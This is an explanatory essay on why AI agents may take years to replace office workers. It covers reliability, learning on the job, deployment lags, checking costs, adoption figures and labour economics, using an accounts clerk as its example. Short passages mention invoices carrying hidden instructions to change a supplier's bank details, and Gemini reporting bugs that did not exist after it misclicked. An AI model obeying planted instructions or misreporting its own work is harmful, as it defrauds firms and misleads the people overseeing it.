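Checking an agent's work along the way is more efficient than checking only at the end. If the risk of failure is constant, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 95.8% chance of getting through any given hour of a 16-hour task. If someone checks its work after every hour and lets it redo a failed hour once, it completes the whole task 97% of the time. If someone checks only at the end and lets it redo a failed task once, it succeeds 75% of the time.

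In practice, however, repeated attempts at a task are not independent. METR says that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, one attempt at each task would complete about 50% of them, and unlimited attempts would complete about 67%. Retrying would still be worthwhile if someone could identify the remaining third, because a person could then do those tasks.

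Imperfect checking matters even more. Suppose an agent gets 80% of its work right, and a checker catches nine in ten bad results and never rejects a good one. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, 2.4% of what it delivers will be wrong. If the checker catches only half of the bad results, 11% will be wrong. More attempts don't lower these error rates, because the remaining errors are ones the checker misses. Programmers can often check code by running it. An accounts office can check that its ledger balances, but that won't catch a payment to a fraudster's bank account.

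Retrying also works only if the first mistake did no lasting harm. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that few of them penalize mistakes. The clerk can correct a wrong ledger entry but may not be able to recover a wrong payment.

Most of the clerk's year consists of short tasks by METR's definition, which counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. She handles a thousand invoices a month, most of which take a few minutes, so an agent in her job would need a very high success rate on short tasks more than a long time horizon. At a 99% success rate, it would get 120 invoices wrong in a year. A careless clerk might do no better, but a good clerk would know which invoices she was unsure about.

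In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suggested a way to test whether more computing power alone could make agents reliable. A small team would build an agent that checked everything three times and was too slow and expensive to sell, but reliable enough to plan a wedding. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect high costs to last. But he had seen nothing to suggest that computing power alone would be enough.

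The Center for AI Safety tried something similar in 2026 when it gave agents a second AI as a critic. The best agent still fails more than half of the freelance projects in the Center's test, which somewhat supports Narayanan's doubts. But the best score more than doubled between September's leading models and November's, so better models may yet complete most of the projects, even though extra checking was not enough.

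### Does an agent get better at its job?

The best-known argument about learning comes from a 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that people are useful at work largely because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, and that language models do not learn this way. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play one note, sending her away when it goes wrong, and giving the next student written instructions, a method that would never teach anyone to play, however good the instructions were.

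A model's knowledge and skills are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed once customers are using it. During a session, the model can also use whatever is in its context window, the text it can read at one time, but this doesn't change the weights. If an agent spends all of Monday working out why a supplier's invoices never match and nobody saves what it found, it will start from nothing on Tuesday.

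In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (early 2025), the blogger Steve Newman distinguished two speeds of learning. One is slow improvement with experience, such as getting better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches. The other is progress on one hard problem after several days of struggling with it. Newman suspected that AI would need a technical breakthrough to do both, and another to get proper access to information outside its weights. Mainly for this reason, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without a lot of luck.

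Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agrees about the gap but now expects it to close soon. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in April 2026 he listed continuous learning, memory and consistency among the problems researchers still had to solve. In December 2025 he had said AGI might be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, partly because of progress with agents.

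The usual reply is that an agent doesn't need to learn as people do, because it has three substitutes.

The first is a longer context window, so that the agent can read the history of the job before each task. This suits the clerk's work quite well, since many of her decisions have left a trace in emails and the ledger. But several years of her correspondence is very long, and Tom's Guide says that even with increasingly large windows, AI assistants lose track of important information and struggle to connect details across long tasks.

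Agents can also keep written notes. If an agent notes that a certain supplier invoices twice, it can look this up next month. Newman's fast scenario includes AI that creates and revises its own notes and to-do lists. Notes work well for facts but less well for skills, because the clerk may not be able to explain what makes an invoice look suspicious. And if an agent misunderstands why something failed, it will record the wrong lesson and follow it every month.

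Frequent retraining is the third substitute. AI companies now release new models every few months. For example, Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between summer and November 2026. Each version may be better at accounting in general, but its developer trains it for all customers, so it won't know one company's suppliers. Training a separate version for each firm could solve this, if the firm had enough examples with reliable feedback and was willing to use them for training.

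Public systems still rely on such substitutes. Tom's Guide notes that models don't automatically update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new. Yet models of this kind have gone from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index and, by METR's estimate, have helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast. AI can therefore do much valuable work without human-like learning. But these gains don't show that it could keep a job for years, because freelance projects end before experience matters much, and Anthropic's researchers can keep track of what the agents forget.

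Patel has revised his view since METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi lists him among the people who updated their timelines in November 2026.

Researchers could test whether an AI agent learns on the job by keeping it in the same role for a year, without changing the model, and comparing its errors in the first month with those in the twelfth. If notes and long context are enough for it to learn, its error rate should fall about as much as a new clerk's. If agents could learn this way, a company could also copy what one had learned to all its others, which it cannot do with people.

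### What nobody has written down

Some of what the clerk knows was never written down. The finance officer whom Toner describes, for example, has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Agents have trouble with this kind of work. METR found in its original paper that they struggled when they had to seek out relevant information or had no clear feedback on how they were doing.

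This can't be the whole explanation, because a new employee doesn't know these things either. She finds out by asking people, watching what happens and remembering what she learns. Agents can ask questions too, and they can read years of company email much faster than a person can. So missing knowledge matters mainly if agents are bad at acquiring it, or if colleagues won't tell them things. Toner suspects the second problem is real. AI is already good at building a relationship with one person by text, but she thinks this is very different from earning a supplier's trust over several years, or running a video call full of people who want different things.

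Narayanan argues that agents will have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real work inside organisations. This limits the speed of progress, because unusual cases take time to turn up and few organisations want an agent to make its first mistakes on their work. Cotra replies that AI may become good at learning in general, mainly through training on games, code and simulated workplaces. It could then join a company and learn its ways from a few examples, as a person does. Narayanan agrees that if skills from such training carried over this well, it would count heavily against his view.

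### Deciding what to do, and noticing mistakes

Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear which task needs doing, the goals can change halfway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. An experienced clerk might also do something no benchmark task would ask for, such as noticing that half of the awkward invoices come from one badly designed order form and suggesting a change to it.

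In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published tests that involve some of this kind of judgement. When models designed new ways of evaluating AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, AI's abilities on some tasks with checkable answers continued to grow exponentially.

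METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, and most people would probably fail to impress them too, so AI's failure to do so doesn't show that it has no judgement. But we would expect the difference between the two kinds of task if reinforcement learning works best on answers that a computer can grade.

Noticing one's own mistakes is a related skill, and retries are of little use without it. Toner describes a 2025 experiment called AI Village, in which several models competed to sell merchandise online. Google's Gemini sold some, then wrote a blog post reporting technical bugs, including an unresponsive publish button. According to an editor's note on the post, almost none of the bugs existed. Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place and had not detected the mistake. An employee might misclick too, but she or a colleague would probably work out why.

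METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes, whereas earlier ones tended to repeat the same unsuccessful action. AI still has difficulty judging finished work. For example, the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was far more lenient with the newer models' work than its human evaluators were. An agent that judges its own work as leniently will often confidently submit bad work.

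### Using ordinary software

Most office programs are built for users who can see a screen and move a mouse. An agent often has to work from pictures of the screen and decide where to click, so poor vision can make it fail at tasks it could otherwise do. Toner points out that in 2024, models that could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

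Developers measure agents' progress at using computers with tests, the best known of which is OSWorld, released in 2024. It gives an agent a virtual computer with ordinary programs and a task, such as editing a spreadsheet, then automatically checks the result. Because the checking is automatic, developers can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, so clumsy clicking is one of the weaknesses most likely to be fixed soon. Agents can sometimes avoid the screen altogether by connecting to a program directly.

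A high score on such a test would show that an agent can operate the software, but not that it knows which of three supplier lists on the shared drive is current.

### Will the gaps fill in?

Toner argues that AI may keep getting better while remaining bad at some important things. She gives reasons to expect uneven progress across tasks, including differences in how easily a computer can verify success, how much of the context exists as text, and whether anyone is trying to trick the system. One of her examples is arranging summer camps for several children, which involves dates, reviews and where their friends are going. The task is not intellectually demanding, but it would be hard to turn into a training signal.

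She thinks AI could eventually surpass people at nearly everything, and could be very disruptive well before then. She argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will have large effects of their own.

The opposing view is that AI's weaknesses are temporary. Toner's clearest example is a chart by Aschenbrenner that labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. People who hold this view often add that once AI can do AI research, it will fix its remaining weaknesses, although it would still need data and feedback from real workplaces.

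The evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR's judgement tests fit Toner's argument, but the November jump on the Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with it. Much of the work in the index is visual and people grade it as a whole, so the jump was not confined to work that a computer can easily mark.

Both sides could also be right, because AI's skills could remain equally uneven while all of them improve. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose AI's time horizon for one skill were a thousand times shorter than for another, and both doubled every four months. The ratio between them would stay the same, but AI would reach any given level in the weaker skill about 40 months after reaching it in the stronger one, since a thousandfold gap is about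 ten doublings. If each doubling took seven months, the delay would be almost six years.

These delays are only illustrations, because time horizons are a poor guide outside software. But they show why an average score is a bad way to predict when AI could replace a whole job. If the clerk's job stays the same, an agent can't take it over until it is good enough at the part it does worst.

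## Why does it take firms years to put capable AI to work?

If an AI agent became good enough at every part of the accounts clerk's job, including the phone calls, her employer would still have to connect it to the ledger, decide which payments it may make, and find out whether to trust it. People who agree on when such an agent will arrive can disagree by decades about when most accounts offices will use one.

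The best-known argument that deployment will take decades is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will transform the economy only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work.

### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

The essay divides the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product. Diffusion is the change in organisations, laws and norms that lets people get the full benefit from it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, list what limits the speed of each stage.

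| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps | Unreliability, and the work of fitting a model to a use |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisational change, laws and norms |

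AI can become available quickly but still be adopted slowly. When OpenAI improves a model, it can offer it to hundreds of millions of people the same day. Yet almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They also describe slow adoption in medicine. Most American doctors said in a survey that they use AI, but this includes having it transcribe their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

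Later stages can also hold back earlier ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a 2025 review of the essay, contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo. AlphaZero needed three hours of playing chess against itself to surpass every human player in history. Waymo has been developing self-driving cars for about twenty years because the cars learn from field trials. If most office work resembles driving more than chess, slow adoption will also slow the agents' improvement.

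Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that AI progress will slow down. In their guide, they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument. This makes the argument robust, but it also means that the test scores in earlier sections can't refute it. Testing it requires looking at what happens inside firms.

### One company hands over its invoices

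The clerk's employer receives a thousand invoices a month. Imagine that it buys an agent that can, in principle, do her job.

The agent needs the purchase orders, the delivery records, the contracts and the ledger. These may sit in separate systems that spell a supplier's name differently, and the warehouse may keep delivery notes on paper. A better model helps a lot, because it can read scans and work out that two names belong to one supplier. But it can't recover information that nobody recorded, and whoever runs the warehouse system has to agree to give the agent access. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School says in Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, possibly because the data is faulty or employees don't know what they are working with.

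Then the company has to decide what the agent may do. Many firms don't let the person who adds a supplier to the system also approve payments to it, since that would make fraud easy. An agent that does the whole job would have both powers, unless the company splits the work between two agents or still has a manager approve payments. Better models don't speed up this decision and may make it harder, because a more capable agent can make use of more access and do more damage with it.

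To check that the agent is secure, the company has to test what it does when an invoice contains hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details. Newer models may resist such attacks better, but attackers get better models too. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of getting an organisation to adopt AI. Forgers could therefore start using capable agents before accounts offices do.

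The largest savings probably come from redesigning the work, such as by using the web form that rejects invoices without a matching order. An agent could build the form in an afternoon, but suppliers would then have to use it, and a large supplier may refuse to change its own system for one mid-sized customer. The Tribune's *AI growth outpacing infrastructure, organisational change, creating new bottlenecks*, an agency report on a September 2026 McKinsey study, says that outside a small group of high performers, only about a quarter of the organisations surveyed had redesigned their workflows around AI. The others had added AI tools to existing processes.

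The firm must also decide whether the clerk, her manager or the software's seller is responsible for a wrong payment, and lawyers may spend months agreeing on the contract. Finally, the clerk, who used to process invoices herself, has to learn to supervise the AI that processes them, spot its typical mistakes and know when to overrule it. Fuller says companies rarely train people formally, so employees use AI like "glorified Google" and managers conclude that it isn't much good.

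Better models shorten the technical work in this project, such as cleaning data and connecting systems, but do much less to shorten the steps that need someone's agreement. If the project takes 18 months and half of that is technical work, a model that did the technical work instantly would cut the project to nine months. Further improvements in the model would not shorten it further.

### How long must someone check the agent's work?

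Checking deserves separate treatment, because its cost can wipe out the saving and because better models reduce it in a less obvious way.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process 1,000 invoices a month, and an employee takes three minutes to check each one, at a cost of $2 in wages. Checking every invoice takes 50 hours and costs $2,000 a month, however accurate the agent is. A more accurate agent saves checking time only if the company decides to check less.

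When should it? If the agent makes a mistake on a share *p* of invoices, an uncaught mistake costs *L* on average, and checking catches every mistake, then checking is worth its cost of *c* when

p × L > c

With checks at $2 each, the break-even loss is *c*/*p*:

| Agent's error rate | Checking pays if an uncaught mistake costs more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | $40 |
| 1% | $200 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 |

So as the agent improves, the company can stop checking small invoices first and keep checking large ones.

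The company has to know the error rate, and measuring it takes time. If it checks *n* invoices and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1%, it needs 300 clean invoices, or about nine days' worth. To show that it is below 0.1%, it needs 3,000, which takes three months. If the developer releases a new model in that time and the company switches, it has to start again or assume that the new model makes no new kinds of mistake.

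Rarer tasks take much longer to test. The clerk closes the books twelve times a year. To be equally confident that an agent gets fewer than one month-end in ten wrong, the company would need to see it complete 30 in a row correctly, which would take two and a half years.

One way round this is for the company to run the agent on old records, where it might get through five years of month-ends in a day. But performance on old data can be misleading. *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when Epic validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

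The other way is to pool experience. If 300 companies use the same agent, they complete 300 month-ends in a single month. The agent's seller could collect the results and publish the error rate, so new customers would not have to start from zero. This works well if accounts offices are similar, but badly if each has its own odd suppliers and outdated guidance. Pooling is probably the most promising way to shorten the lag, and it depends more on firms sharing their failures than on better AI.

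### Electric motors and telephone operators

Narayanan and Kapoor like to compare AI to the electrification of factories. A summary of their argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, dates the electric motor to the 1880s and the resulting gains in factory productivity to the 1920s.

The economist Paul David explained the delay in 1990 by comparing computers with electrification. Factories ran on a single steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Many owners just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. According to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's argument, this produced almost no measurable gain. The gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged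 in the order that materials moved through them. *On the Dynamo and Email* recounts that before then, electricity brought complications as well as benefits, and many owners stayed with steam.

An accounts office that uses AI to match invoices but changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced only its engine, while switching to the web form is closer to building the new factory.

Reorganising also costs money before it brings a return. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. When a company spends staff time on training and new procedures, economic statistics include the wages but leave out most of the value of what the staff have built. Measured productivity therefore falls, then rises when the new procedures pay off. If a ten-person office assigns one person full-time to the changeover and therefore handles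 a tenth fewer invoices, its measured productivity falls by 10%, even if the changeover will later let five people do the same work.

This plausibly explains why useful technology can take years to show up in productivity figures. It is also a convenient explanation for anyone selling AI, because productivity would be flat whether firms were investing wisely or wasting their money. We can test the theory only once the predicted upturn is overdue.

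Firms can take decades to replace workers even when a machine can already do the job, as happened with telephone operators. Semafor reports that the United States still had 340,000 switchboard operators in the 1950s, and that the job took at least six decades to disappear after automatic switching was invented. Phone companies thought customers would find dialling too laborious, and operators also passed on messages and knew their customers. The number of operators somewhat overstates the delay, because demand for calls can grow while machines take over. If calls grow tenfold and machines handle nine in ten, operators have as much work as before.

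These cases may apply less to software that installs in minutes, because motors and telephone exchanges were heavy equipment. A factory owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had good reason to wait until they wore out, and phone companies had to replace exchanges and give customers telephones with dials. An accounts office can switch to an AI agent without altering its building.

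Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, whereas in the 1990s people had to save up for a computer and then wait for dial-up connections to get cheaper. They think this easier access has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still need time to change their habits, and organisations need longer.

Whether "slightly" is right depends on how much of the forty-year delay in electrification was due to buildings and how much to people working out what a good electric factory looks like. The dates alone don't show how much each contributed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons, and these took off within years. But they mostly spread among consumers, who don't need a manager's approval to start using an app. For replacing workers, the better comparison is how long firms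 took to reorganise around the internet. Narayanan's slides put that at a few decades, with small effects on productivity.

The historical cases show that a working machine can take decades to come into full use. They are weaker evidence that AI will take that long, because offices mostly lack the durable equipment that slowed adoption in factories and telephone companies.

### How much do firms use AI now?

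The most representative figures come from the US Census Bureau. Until late 2025, it asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated in November 2025 that, weighted by employment, the share was 11% and had recently fallen by a percentage point. Some researchers thought the question too narrow, since a manager might not count an AI-written email as producing goods or services. The bureau has since changed the wording, so the old and new figures are not comparable. Under the new wording, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026.

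That is half a percentage point a month. At that rate, half of US firms would be using AI by early 2031, or by 2029 if growth were exponential. Firms count as users if they use AI for anything, which is far less than having it take over a job.

Other surveys in 2025 found higher use but also little growth. A tracker run by Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues found that 12.1% of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later, Mint reports. In another survey, the share who used it at work at all fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. That a fifth of users stopped within three months is hard to believe, so the fall probably reflects how the survey was done more than a change in AI use. All these figures predate the stronger agents of 2026.

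McKinsey's 2026 survey found that 89% of organisations were using AI in at least one part of the business, although only 46% had moved beyond the pilot stage. The Census figure is much lower, partly because the bureau samples all kinds of American firms, most of which are small. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit had stayed at 37%.

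In Mint's *Here’s how long it will take for AI to reach its potential*, Mollick, the business professor, calls the idea that companies are stuck in pilot mode outdated. The article cites a Wharton study in which three quarters of 801 executives reported positive returns from AI. This is compatible with McKinsey's 37%, because a project can pay for itself and still be too small to affect a company's total profit. Executives may also judge their own projects generously. In October 2026, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo was far more negative, seeing no financial payoff for companies outside the technology industry and no sign of faster productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). This is a second-hand report of one firm's reading of the data, and the J-curve predicts the same thing at this stage.

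Software development has gone furthest in adopting AI, but much of the gain disappears before it reaches customers. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

If activity measures speed, programmers write code 2.8 times as fast. Releases would then rise by 30% if writing code made up about 36% of the work and everything else took as long as before. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%, because deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it would still take as long. Real projects are more complicated, but the pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI tends to speed up the parts of a workflow that were not holding it back.

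### Users and revenue

ChatGPT has a remarkable number of users, but that figure doesn't show how many of them have changed the way they work. People who think AI is spreading at record speed usually cite ChatGPT's first 100 million users, which it reached in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that charts of this growth compare ChatGPT with services such as Facebook, which was of little use to people until their friends joined, and Spotify, which at first required an invitation. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Growth then picked up again, and in October 2025 OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users.

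The time people spend using AI is a better measure of adoption than the number who have tried it. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But most people used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that surveys of adults miss the AI that companies build into their own software, and probably miss the heaviest users too.

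Revenue reflects both. OpenAI's annualised revenue, roughly its latest month's sales times twelve, was over $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion in late September 2026. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Neither of these 2026 figures is audited. If they are roughly right, the two companies together now take in more than twice the $50 billion a year that JPMorgan Chase estimated in late 2025 for all AI revenue.

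OpenAI's sales more than tripled in about the time it took the share of American firms using AI to rise by a fifth. The comparison is loose, because the sales are worldwide and include consumers, but it suggests that AI is spreading slowly to new firms while firms that already use it are using far more of it. This only partly supports the slow-deployment view, since most companies are waiting but the others could be moving fast enough to matter.

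In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel, who studies how people take up technologies, nevertheless considers the pattern so far completely normal. Vinsel says most people wait until early adopters have shown them that a tool is useful and easy to use. If this is right, adoption could speed up as soon as convincing examples appear in each industry.

### Could an AI worker just start on Monday?

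People who expect a short deployment lag have a good reply to most of this. They say it treats AI as software, when a drop-in remote worker would be more like a new colleague. When the company hired the clerk, it gave her a login, a manager and a spending limit rather than rebuilding its ledger, and she worked out the rest by reading and asking questions. An agent that could do the same would fit into a company already organised around workers like it. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that this could set AI apart from earlier technologies, because AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas firms had to restructure jobs to suit those technologies.

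If such an agent existed, it would remove much of the lag. Firms would no longer have to redesign the work, and the comparison with factories would be much weaker, since an electric motor could not rearrange the factory by itself.

But firms trust new clerks partly for reasons that don't apply to an agent. A clerk has references, she can lose her job or go to prison, and her weaknesses are probably much like those of other clerks the company has employed. If a forged invoice fools her, only one company loses money, whereas a forger who fools an agent used by ten thousand companies can send the same invoice to all of them. An employer would therefore be sensible to ask for more evidence about the agent than about her. Once there is enough evidence, though, it covers every copy of the agent, while the employer takes a new risk with each clerk.

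Proponents also expect AI to do the integration work. Agents could clean the data, connect the systems, test for hidden instructions, design the web form, and write the clerk's training course. Much of what consultants now charge for would become cheap. This is probably right, and it would particularly help small companies that can't afford consultants. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. In the invoice example, these were the warehouse manager's agreement, the suppliers' cooperation, and the months of error-free work. An agent might be more persuasive than a consultant, but the manager and suppliers would still have to agree.

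Competition could spread AI despite the people who refuse it. A new bookkeeping company run almost entirely by AI would have no old systems to connect and no staff to retrain. If it charged half as much, the clerk's employer might hire it and close its own accounts office without ever integrating an agent. *Lab vs. Life* mentions nimble startups, countries with little regulation and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws. Doug Elmendorf, an economist at Harvard, doubts that appeals to keep workers will do much to counter the desire to produce at the lowest possible cost.

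How fast this works depends on how fast the newcomers can grow. If AI-run companies had 0.1% of the bookkeeping market and doubled their share every year, they would need nine years to reach half of it, or three years if they doubled it every four months. They could get more labour by copying their agents, but they would have to persuade customers to hand over their accounts, and those customers would have the same doubts about errors and fraud as the clerk's employer. In banking or medicine they would also need licences. Lags should therefore be short where the product is digital, mistakes do little harm and customers can switch easily, as in stock illustrations, and long in hospitals.

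Anthropic is something like this new kind of firm. It is young, its staff are technical, and it makes the AI it uses. If the wider economy is only a year and a half behind it, as McCrory thinks, "decades" is far too pessimistic an estimate of how long firms take to change. But other firms may copy how Anthropic's programmers work without finding a model for their accounting departments.

### Critics of the thesis

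Some critics accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about firms but still reject their conclusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that "they're probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not about AI. Earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world, while AI can do some of the thinking, so a slow start would not make the eventual change an ordinary one. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it leaves the forecast for jobs over the next decade mostly unchanged.

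theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, goes further and offers a short proof. There are some number of jobs. If AI does a job better than a person, it will end up doing that job. AI can do everything better than a person. It follows that AI ends up doing all the jobs, including any new ones that it creates. theahura concludes that the whole debate comes down to whether AI can learn everything people can do.

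The proof includes no timeline for replacement. Automatic switches did end up doing the operators' job, consistent with its second premise, but it took six decades. A person who is 40 when AI becomes better at her job has good reason to care whether it replaces her in two years or thirty, and Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing about that timing. They would also dispute the claim about new jobs, since in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) they expect people to keep moving to tasks that AI has not yet taken over.

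One weakness of their own position is that it is hard to test. They call its core almost tautological, and they have declined to say what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only within the rival view. A reader who wants to know whether the thesis is failing can therefore do little but watch surveys and economic statistics that may lag by years. In a footnote to their guide, they do accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. When they wrote that in September 2025, they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it, but METR's findings at Anthropic have made that view harder to defend.

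## What happens to a job when AI can do most of its tasks?

An AI agent may do most but not all of the accounts clerk's work for a long time. Whether she keeps her job during that period depends partly on how much faster the agent makes her and partly on whether anyone wants more of what she produces.

### How much faster does the work get?

Suppose she works 40 hours a week, and AI can take over tasks that fill 32 of them, such as matching invoices and entering them in the ledger. She still has to instruct the agent and check its results, which takes 3.2 hours, a tenth of the time she used to spend on those tasks. The other eight hours, mostly phone calls and awkward emails, stay the same. A week's work now takes her 11.2 hours, so in a full week she could do about 3.6 times as much as before.

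In general, if AI makes a share *s* of a worker's hours *k* times as productive, her output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

For the clerk, *s* is 0.8 and *k* is 10, which gives 1/0.28, or about 3.57. Engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a computer program will run when only part of it can be sped up.

The eight hours of work that AI can't do are her bottleneck tasks, and they soon limit her output more than the AI's speed does. If the agent became twice as fast at its share of the work, her output would rise from 3.6 times the old level to 4.2 times. If it instead stayed at the same speed but learned to do four of the eight hours, her output would rise to 5.3 times. An agent that did 90% of her hours instantly would make her at most ten times as productive. With instant AI, automating the first half of her hours doubles her output, and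 so does going from 98% to 99%.

The formula is based on hours, so counting tasks can be misleading. If AI can do nine of the ten tasks in a job description but the tenth fills half the week, output at most doubles. The formula also assumes that handing over some tasks doesn't slow down her remaining work. If she learned which suppliers to distrust by matching invoices, her phone calls may take longer once the agent does the matching.

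### Does faster work mean fewer workers?

If the company has ten clerks and the number of invoices depends only on what it buys, about three of them could now do all the work. But a bookkeeping firm that serves small businesses could lower its prices and win customers who now keep their own books.

Economists describe this difference with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price falls in line with the cost of labour. If each worker produces 3.57 times as much, the price drops to 28% of its old level, and customers buy 3.57^e times as much. Each unit also takes only 28% of the labour it used to, so employment changes by a factor of

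3.57^(e − 1)

| Price elasticity | Sales, compared with before | Jobs, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 0.28 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 0.53 times |
| 1 | 3.6 times | 1.0 times |
| 1.5 | 6.7 times | 1.9 times |

The table assumes that wages are the firm's only cost and don't change, that AI is free, and that competition forces firms to pass on every saving. It also assumes that elasticity stays the same throughout a 72% fall in price.

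This result depends heavily on some of the assumptions. If wages are only half of the firm's costs and the rest stay fixed, the price falls by just 36%. At an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 45% instead of nearly doubling. Cheaper work therefore creates jobs only if customers respond strongly to price and labour makes up most of that price.

The formula also treats customers' incomes as fixed, which is reasonable for one occupation but not if AI replaces people everywhere at once. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models a spiral in which each firm automates to save on wages, workers spend less, and other firms respond to weak sales by automating more. The richest fifth of Americans account for an estimated 47–65% of consumer spending, and many of them do the office work most exposed to AI. Chen calls the model a stress test rather than a forecast,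 and the spiral doesn't occur if AI creates new work for people quickly enough.

Radiology shows how a job can survive a lot of automation. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. The article draws on *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who describe most jobs as bundles of tasks that must be done together. Besides looking for abnormalities, a radiologist checks them against the patient's history, decides how urgent they are, tells other people about them and signs the report. The shortage doesn't show that cheaper scans increased demand, because an ageing population also needs more scans.

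### Bottlenecks across an economy

Whole economies have bottlenecks too, because some industries improve quickly and others hardly at all. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that the slow industries take up a growing share of the economy, a pattern now called Baumol's cost disease. Farming, for example, became so productive that food got cheap. People didn't eat much more, so they spent a larger share of their money on services that were harder to speed up.

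*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this idea to automation. In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so people eventually have very little left to do. Workers still earn about two thirds of national income, because the few tasks that need them are essential and machines have made everything else cheap.

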